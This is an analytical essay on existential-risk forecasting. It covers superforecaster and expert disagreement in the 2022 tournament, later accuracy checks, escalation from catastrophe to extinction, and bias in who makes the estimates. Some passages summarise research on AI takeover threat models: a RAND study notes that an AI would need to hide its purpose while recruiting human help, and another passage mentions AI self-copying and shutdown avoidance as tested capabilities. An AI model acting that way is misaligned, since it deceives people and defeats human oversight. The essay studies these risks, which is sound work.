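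In percentage points, superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But the ratios were similar for the two risks. The experts' estimate of extinction was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease, so the reasons for the disagreement were not only about AI.

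The ratio is also smaller for later dates. The experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100.

The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates for every hazard. Among those in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. That gap is less than threefold, compared with eightfold between the full groups, but the top fifth included only five AI experts.

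The superforecasters' better scores may be weak evidence for the lower estimates, because they scored better only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community, and Hadshar suggests that they may have known one another's views from earlier discussions.

The scoring could also favour low answers if it measures error in percentage points. Suppose each forecaster predicts that the group's median will match her own estimate, and the median is 0.4%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.01% will miss by 0.39 percentage points, while one who believes it is 10% will miss by 9.6. The first will appear much better at predicting other people's views, although both just assumed that others agreed with them.

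The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards. But when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on them, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

### Did the experts know something the others didn't?

Within the AI profession, knowledge of AI safety does seem to be linked to concern about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people go looking for the arguments.

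In the tournament, however, the experts had months to share what they knew, and the teams' written summaries contain the main arguments on both sides. Those who doubted that AI would cause human extinction wrote that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use biological weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

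The two groups also differed on how fast AI would develop. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, and the median AI expert gave 15%. Transformative AI here means AI accompanied by a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. If this were their only disagreement, the groups should have given similar risk estimates when told to assume that the technology had arrived.

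| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| If transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey. Artificial general intelligence here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world about as much. The ratio between the two groups' estimates is smaller when both make the same assumption about technology, so different expectations about the speed of progress probably explain part of the gap, but a good deal of it remains.

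Even that is uncertain, because the question's wording changed between the rows. The later survey asked for the chance of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. For artificial general intelligence, superforecasters answered 1% and experts 6%, the same figures they had given for extinction from any cause with no assumption, so some people may have been answering that earlier question again.

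Participants also disagreed much less about the next few years. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 short-range indicators. If two groups expect nearly the same developments for the rest of the decade but still disagree eightfold about extinction, their disagreement is unlikely to come mainly from facts that one side has and the other lacks.

### Different starting points

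A person's general sense of how often the world changes drastically would affect their forecasts for every hazard at once, which fits the correlation between forecasts for different hazards. It would also explain why arguments changed people's forecasts so little. By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. That isn't extraordinarily strong evidence, but a superforecaster who thinks a clever argument for catastrophe is about as easy to write whether its conclusion is true or false will get almost no evidence from reading one.

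Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated the long-run AI risk that other people would report.

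The overestimate is a real mistake, since what other people said is on record. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence. Someone who believes that AI will be safe until it surpasses humans, and then very dangerous, would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Confirmation bias could equally have kept the superforecasters from changing their forecasts.

### Effort, recruitment and small numbers

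Perhaps participants would have changed their forecasts if they had engaged more with each other. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

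These are good reasons to expect little persuasion in this particular tournament. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, and a shorter but more personal attempt at persuasion the following spring had much the same result.

The commenter who noted the dropout rates thought the disagreement might have arisen from who signed up. Spending months debating existential risk is a more usual hobby for superforecasters than for, say, nuclear engineers, so the experts who agreed to do it may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. Many also had ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long taken that idea seriously. The commenter suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison.

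Nobody has run that comparison, but other studies give some indication. The thousands of AI researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction alone, so they don't seem much more alarmed than the AI researchers who answer surveys. The 2024 study of nuclear risk made an effort to recruit experts who disagreed with one another, and their median was still five times the superforecasters'. Recruitment may have widened the gap in the tournament, but a gap of similar size has appeared with other experts.

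Many participants may also be unable to handle very small probabilities. Members of the public gave far lower answers when the institute's experiment used odds, and experts might have done the same. An institute employee, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts because most already had carefully thought-out views. A commenter replied that even an effect far smaller than the public's could change experts' estimates a thousandfold.

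Experts may also have anchored on earlier forecasts. The background material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were 5%. But superforecasters had the same material and still ended at 0.38%, so anchoring explains the gap only if experts are more susceptible to it. Superforecasters do seem comfortable giving very small probabilities, since they put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish one in a million from one in ten thousand.

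### A second attempt, with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and 11 people concerned about it, all experts. The concerned group were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

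The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, this time with video calls. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

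| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The discussions accounted for little of even this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

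In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute considered whether the participants had simply misunderstood one another. It found moderate evidence that they hadn't, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The study is the best available test of whether poor engagement prevented agreement in the tournament, but it had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published it in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

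The two groups differed in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread species unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones such as large mammals often die out. Here again, the groups chose different reference classes. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous.

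Despite their different headline figures, the two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we have over other species. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One commenter objected that this question lumps together a hostile takeover and a future in which humans gradually turn themselves into machines.

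The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being in that time. These outcomes are broader than those in the question about 2100, so the sceptics' 30% can't be compared directly with their 0.12% for 2100. Still, it suggests that the groups differed mainly about when AI might go badly wrong. Several sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

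### Looking for questions that would settle it

Participants in the collaboration also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

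It is hard to do much better, for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to narrow the gap between them, however strongly each would react. Suppose Maya's estimate is 20% and Tom's is 1%.

| | Maya | Tom | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
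| Before the event | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Both thought it 50% likely, and it happens | 30% | 1.9% | 28.1 |
| Both thought it 50% likely, and it doesn't happen | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Maya thought it 80% likely and Tom 20%, and it happens | 24% | 4.2% | 19.8 |
| Maya thought it 80% likely and Tom 20%, and it doesn't happen | 4% | 0.2% | 3.8 |

When Maya and Tom both think the event is 50% likely, the average gap afterwards is 19 points, the same as before. When they disagree about how likely it is, Maya expects the gap to shrink to 16.6 points and Tom expects it to shrink to 7. A useful crux therefore has to be something they already disagree about, but in the tournament, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't disagreed surprisingly little in their short-range forecasts.

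A question can still teach each person something without bringing them together. One way to measure how much uses entropy, which for a probability p is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy, which measures a forecaster's uncertainty, is zero when she is certain and highest when her estimate is 50%. In an example from the institute, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning the outcome would reduce her entropy from 0.056 to 0.051 on average, about 9% of the reduction from learning for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. At least half of the participants in each group had a question whose answer would reduce their entropy by an average of 5–10% or more. The sceptics' most informative questions were mostly about lethal technology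 and AI systems that seek power, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in making AI safe.

The institute has also tried to find such questions systematically. In its "conditional trees" method, an interviewer asks an expert for her probability of extinction, then asks her to name an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change her estimate a lot. The interviewer can then ask what would change her estimate further if that event had already occurred, and repeat the step for each new event. The answers form a simple Bayesian network of forecasting questions.

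In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. For comparison, they did the same with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The table gives the average value of some of these questions as a share of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

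| Question | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems in some country shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million? | Interviews | 1.59% |
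| Does work on "superalignment" succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |

The last row shows the best of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones. Platform forecasters mostly choose what to answer, and they may choose events that interest them for their own sake. Even the most informative question in the study was only about a sixteenth as informative as an oracle. These figures come from eight people making quick judgements about small conditional probabilities.

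The experts' answers were even less stable. They thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems had shut people out in the way the second row describes. A reader asked why such a shock wouldn't lower the risk by frightening governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which overlapped with these experts, had thought a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents would lower the risk. In August 2024 the institute put four of its most informative questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), which should eventually provide larger samples.

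### Who was right by 2025?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall on those questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

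On AI progress they did not perform equally well. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

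| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. They overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

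The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which led them to make smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology. This looks like the difference in outlook from the adversarial collaboration, and suggests that a habit of either expecting change or doubting it is not reliable across subjects.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The groups' median forecasts did better than individuals and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The rules would do just as well at forecasting existential catastrophe until the year one happened.

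Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks for 2100. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. The test had only 38 questions, so a weak relationship could still exist, but the results so far don't show whether the more worried or the less worried participants are better forecasters.

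The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on the tournament's short-range questions, and they were less accurate on those about AI, the risk on which the two groups' extinction estimates were furthest apart in percentage points. This weakens the superforecasters' position more than the experts', because the main reason to trust superforecasters over specialists is their record of accurate short-range forecasts.

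The four AI results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' expectations by only two or three to one. If they were independent, they would favour them by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios in the table.

They are also evidence about how fast AI progresses, not how dangerous it is. A superforecaster who accepted that she had been wrong about the pace might move towards the 1% her group gave when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. That would still be well below the 3% the AI experts gave without that assumption.

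More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters thought this was 1% likely and the experts 9%.

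## Would a global catastrophe lead to extinction or permanent collapse?

Most estimates of extinction risk depend on an unstated probability that a smaller catastrophe would lead to extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a 9% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 1% chance of extinction. They must have had some view of how often the first leads to the second, but the headline figures don't include it.

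### The escalation probability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relationship out in full. They have AI in mind, but it holds for any hazard:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential | catastrophe) + P(existential without a catastrophe).

The product is Baum's formula, with the escalation probability as its second factor. The last term, which his formula lacks, covers routes that involve no sudden disaster, such as people gradually handing decisions to machines and later being unable to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki call the full formula an accounting identity, meaning that it holds whatever values its terms have, and they don't supply any values.

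The probability that a global catastrophe would escalate to extinction or permanent collapse can rise even as the total risk of those outcomes falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and the chance that it would escalate is 5%, for a total risk of 1%. A treaty then prevents half of the catastrophes, mostly the milder ones. The escalation probability rises to 8% because the remaining catastrophes are more severe on average, but the chance of a catastrophe falls to 10%, so the total risk falls to 0.8%.

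### What the tournament's forecasts imply

Dividing the tournament's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough escalation probability for each hazard by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Causes other than humans | 9% | |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | |
| **Any cause** | **11%** | **30%** |

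The superforecasters' 1.9% for nuclear weapons is close to Ord's 2%, although Ord considered a full-scale war and counted permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether that catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' estimate of extinction from AI was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of a catastrophe was 5.6 times as high, but their implied escalation probability was only 1.4 times as high. For all causes together, the sixfold gap in extinction estimates splits more evenly, into a factor of 2.2 for catastrophe and 2.7 for escalation.

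These figures need careful handling because dividing one median by another can give a very different result from taking the median of each forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 6% and 0.3%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, which implies an escalation probability of 10%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 60% and 1%, so the median ratio is 50% and none of the three is close to 10%.

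The superforecasters' ratios also rise with the forecast date. Based on the medians that Hadshar reports, their ratio for AI is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, which makes sense if they expect later systems to be more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% to 1.9%, and it is less obvious why a nuclear war by 2100 should be about nine times as likely to kill everyone as one by 2030. Arsenals might grow, or participants may just have entered a very small number for any early date.

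### Rodriguez's three cases

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez tries to estimate the chance of escalation to extinction by thinking through what the survivors would do. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water and power, for more than six months. She asks whether humanity would then die out within about a generation. She leaves out later disasters, permanent stagnation and dystopias.

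| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure damage and severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

(One sentence in her discussion of the third case has "fairly likely", but it contradicts her summary and her final judgement, so it looks like a slip.)

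In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. A commenter on her post thinks even this is too pessimistic, because halving the population halves the need for food and doubles the stocks, farmland and accessible fuel per person.

If it did collapse, she expects food and other supplies to last billions of people between several months and a year. People would fight over them, and most would die. The survivors could live on what remained for perhaps a year to a decade, a "grace period" in which to learn to farm, fish and hunt. She cites estimates that the Earth can support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or as many as 3 billion people practising advanced traditional farming.

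The best evidence against Rodriguez's view comes from stranded explorers. The men of the Franklin expedition were fit, trained and well supplied, but they died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived successfully, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people already live by small-scale farming, and that survivors would have books. A popular survival handbook she checked contained almost all the knowledge that could have saved the explorers. She says her largest uncertainty in the first case is whether a starving person could put that knowledge into practice.

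The second case adds a nuclear winter. In the models she cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C in the Southern, so she expects farming to continue in places such as New Zealand and Australia. She thinks the cooling would last at most ten years. For fallout, she starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's area lethal to adults, and scales it down to 7.5% for modern arsenals of roughly 2,500 megatons. That area could include the homes of billions of people, but fallout would not reach lethal levels across most of the planet.

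In the third case, food would spoil long before 800,000 people could eat it all. The new danger is that survivors might be too scattered to have enough children. She roughly calculates that if they lived in evenly spread bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw people together sooner, though fear of infection could keep them apart.

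She spent about one to ten hours on each question and calls the work a first step. She has evidence from the history of human survival without industry and from figures for food stocks, but she relies on her own judgement for how long the violence would last and how many people would learn in time.

### From 99% deaths to the last group

A disaster that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would leave 80 million. A species' minimum viable population is the smallest number that can keep it going. Rodriguez puts this at 100 to 1,000 for humans, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports that as few as 300 might be enough, while others say a few thousand. The disagreement hardly matters, since 80 million is 80,000 times the top of Rodriguez's range. If another 99% of the survivors died,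 800,000 would remain, and a third such loss would leave 8,000.

Falling below the minimum viable population wouldn't guarantee extinction. Rodriguez notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. This is good evidence about the genetic effects of a small founding population, but those 350 people lived among much larger societies, so it is poor evidence about survival after a collapse.

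The 80 million would be in more than one place, and humanity survives if any viable group does. If there are N groups and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that they all die out is q^N. The table uses a very pessimistic q of 99%.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80,000 | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
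| 1 million | 80 | 45% |
| 10 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows are right only if it is 99% likely that practically nobody in a population of a million or more would survive and have children, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose we are 98% sure that conditions after the disaster would be unsurvivable for everyone, and that otherwise each group has an even chance. Any given group then has a 99% chance of dying out (98% plus half of 2%), exactly as in the table, but the chance of extinction with 80,000 groups is now 98% rather than practically zero. Adding more groups protects against local droughts and epidemics, but not against a threat they all share, and it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about whether anyone could survive such a threat.

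Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked, for example by cooling, large natural disasters or shared psychological trauma. She still considers independence a fairly safe assumption for scattered survivors. That assumption seems safest after a war, because the war ends, and least safe after a disease that keeps circulating or when all the survivors have fled to the same habitable region.

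Her third case also depends heavily on how people would group themselves. Her upper limit for the chance that a group dies out is 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. With 800,000 survivors, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000 if they formed groups of 10,000 and almost 17% if they formed groups of 100,000. Nobody has data that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

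Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without other damage. At least 99.999% of people would have to die to reach that point, far more than the 10% that the tournament counts as a catastrophe.

Past disasters are a partial test of whether humanity would survive a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Their descendants still live there, although many of their states no longer exist. Scientists once thought the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humans, but later evidence suggests it hadn't. Both cases support Rodriguez's optimism about extinction, though neither killed anywhere near 99.99% of people worldwide.

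### Famine after a nuclear war

The largest published death tolls for a nuclear war come from hunger. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled six wars in which burning cities put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. They simulated the effects on major crops and wild fish, and estimated the changes in livestock. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

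These numbers are for a scenario in which countries stop trading food and adapt only a little. In models with continued trade and rapid adaptation, people could prevent many of the deaths, possibly all. Researchers also disagree about the amount of soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Xia's results with 2019 work by Reisner and others, which predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists further unknowns, including how many cities would be targets and how long the effects would last. There are no observations of a nuclear winter to check these estimates against.

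Even if Xia and colleagues are right that 5 billion people would die, about 3 billion would survive, and all but one in 600,000 of those survivors would also have to die before the population fell below 5,000. Extinction also depends on what happens in the places where conditions are best, and a global death toll gives little information about those. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Estimating the probability of extinction from Xia's famine would require adding a probability of escalation, which the food models don't include.

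### Could AI finish the job?

Unlike a war, which eventually stops, a hostile AI might keep looking for survivors. In 2025 three researchers at RAND studied whether AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They did not assess whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

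Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of them. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. They judged that ordinary global warming was not an extinction threat, but that deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could be. In Vermeer's view, an AI could not cause extinction in any of these ways by accident. It would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had broken down.

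These conclusions are about plausibility, and the team gave no probabilities. Vermeer doubts that such numbers help policymakers. A study of three known hazards also can't rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of, which is what many of the people most worried about AI fear.

The study suggests why forecasters give AI a much higher escalation probability than nuclear war. Rodriguez's survivors face cold, hunger and conflict with each other. An AI that met all four of Vermeer's conditions would be a common threat to every group, so Rodriguez's multiplication would no longer apply.

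### Would civilisation recover?

A collapse that humanity survives may still be an existential catastrophe if it never ends, so permanent collapse needs its own estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a worldwide collapse, that 2% of such collapses kill everyone, and that 5% of the rest are permanent. Extinction then contributes 0.2 percentage points to the total risk and permanent collapse contributes 0.49, so a forecast that covered only extinction would miss most of the risk.

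One argument for recovery is that survivors would inherit libraries, modern tools, domesticated crops and large amounts of refined metal, none of which the first farmers had. They would also know that things like vaccines and electricity are possible. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to require unusual luck.

Survivors would also have time to recover. At 1% growth a year, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in a little over 900 years, and at 0.1% in about 9,200. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of early humans to estimate a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, which comes to about 1% over 10,000 years. So a natural disaster would probably not end a slow recovery for good. He also cites Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how natural hazards would interact with the fragile systems of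 modern civilisation, though survivors living by simple farming would depend on those systems less.

The usual argument against recovery is that the first industrial societies ran on easily reached coal, and much of that coal is gone. Recovering societies might have to rely on charcoal, water power and whatever coal remained, and nobody knows whether they could industrialise that way. The historical evidence is also weaker for industry than for farming, since industrialisation began only once and then spread. It may have been a rare accident, or it may have been likely to begin elsewhere within a few centuries had it not spread so fast.

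Repeated shocks could also prevent recovery. Even if civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have only a 35% chance of recovering from ten in a row. A society that rebuilt its technology would presumably rebuild its weapons too. Technical recovery could also come with institutions that hold power permanently, for example if the group that first regained industry used it to rule everyone else. For this sort of reason, Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human control over the future as a separate endpoint, which even a wealthy society with a large population could reach.

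Historians have studied many societies that collapsed, but always in a world where others carried on, so there is no base rate for recovery from a global collapse. Estimates of the probability of recovery therefore rest on judgement even more than estimates of the probability of survival do. They would also be hard to check, even after a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date doesn't show that a loss is permanent, and they recommend reporting it simply as failure to recover by that date. For example, a forecasting question could ask whether industry will have returned within 500 years of a collapse, but a claim that the loss was permanent would also have to explain why industry couldn't return after that.

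## Who makes these estimates, and how does that bias them?

Estimates of extinction and recovery rest largely on judgement, so they depend on who makes them. Few people work on existential risk, and many of them chose the subject because it already worried them. Organisers decide whom to invite to a survey, and some of those invited don't answer. The people who make estimates often read the same books and talk to one another, and writers repeat some of their estimates and ignore others. These effects can distort the published numbers, though not always upwards.

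### Who enters the field

Cremer and Kemp describe a small, homogeneous field, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Analytic moral philosophers dominate its most senior positions, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. By the end of 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given about $196 million for work on risks from AI and more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked.

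Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential members share an unusual set of values, including the belief that technology could give our descendants vastly better lives than ours. People with those values have more reason than most to make a career of studying extinction. Their values affect the estimates through how they define existential catastrophe and which hazards they take seriously. Researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone will tend to favour speculative ones such as AI, because nobody can yet rule out the proposed mechanisms. Climate change gets less attention because there is much more evidence about what it can and can't do. If Cremer and Kemp are right, the field's estimates may be too high for AI and too low for climate change.

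They want a wider range of people to study these risks, and cite work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperformed a group whose members were individually better but more alike. But in that model the problem-solvers can tell when one of them has found a better answer, which nobody estimating extinction can do. It seems safer to argue only that people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.

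Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that no single approach dominated it. Cremer and Kemp say that they lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" by writing the paper, and that senior scholars privately warned them that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding. They didn't know whether the warning was justified, and one reader responded by offering to fund in-depth criticism. Fear of losing funding could still keep researchers from publishing dissenting estimates, even if no funder would punish them.

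In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These percentages don't show whether attendees gave higher estimates, which would require comparing them with the experts who hadn't attended. But they do limit how far ties to the movement could have moved the experts' median. Even if every attendee gave a higher estimate than every other expert, removing the attendees would lower the median only to what is now the 29th percentile. That could still be a large drop, because the estimates varied so widely.

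### Who is invited, and who answers

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with half of the answers between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. (The AI Impacts question covered only AI, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

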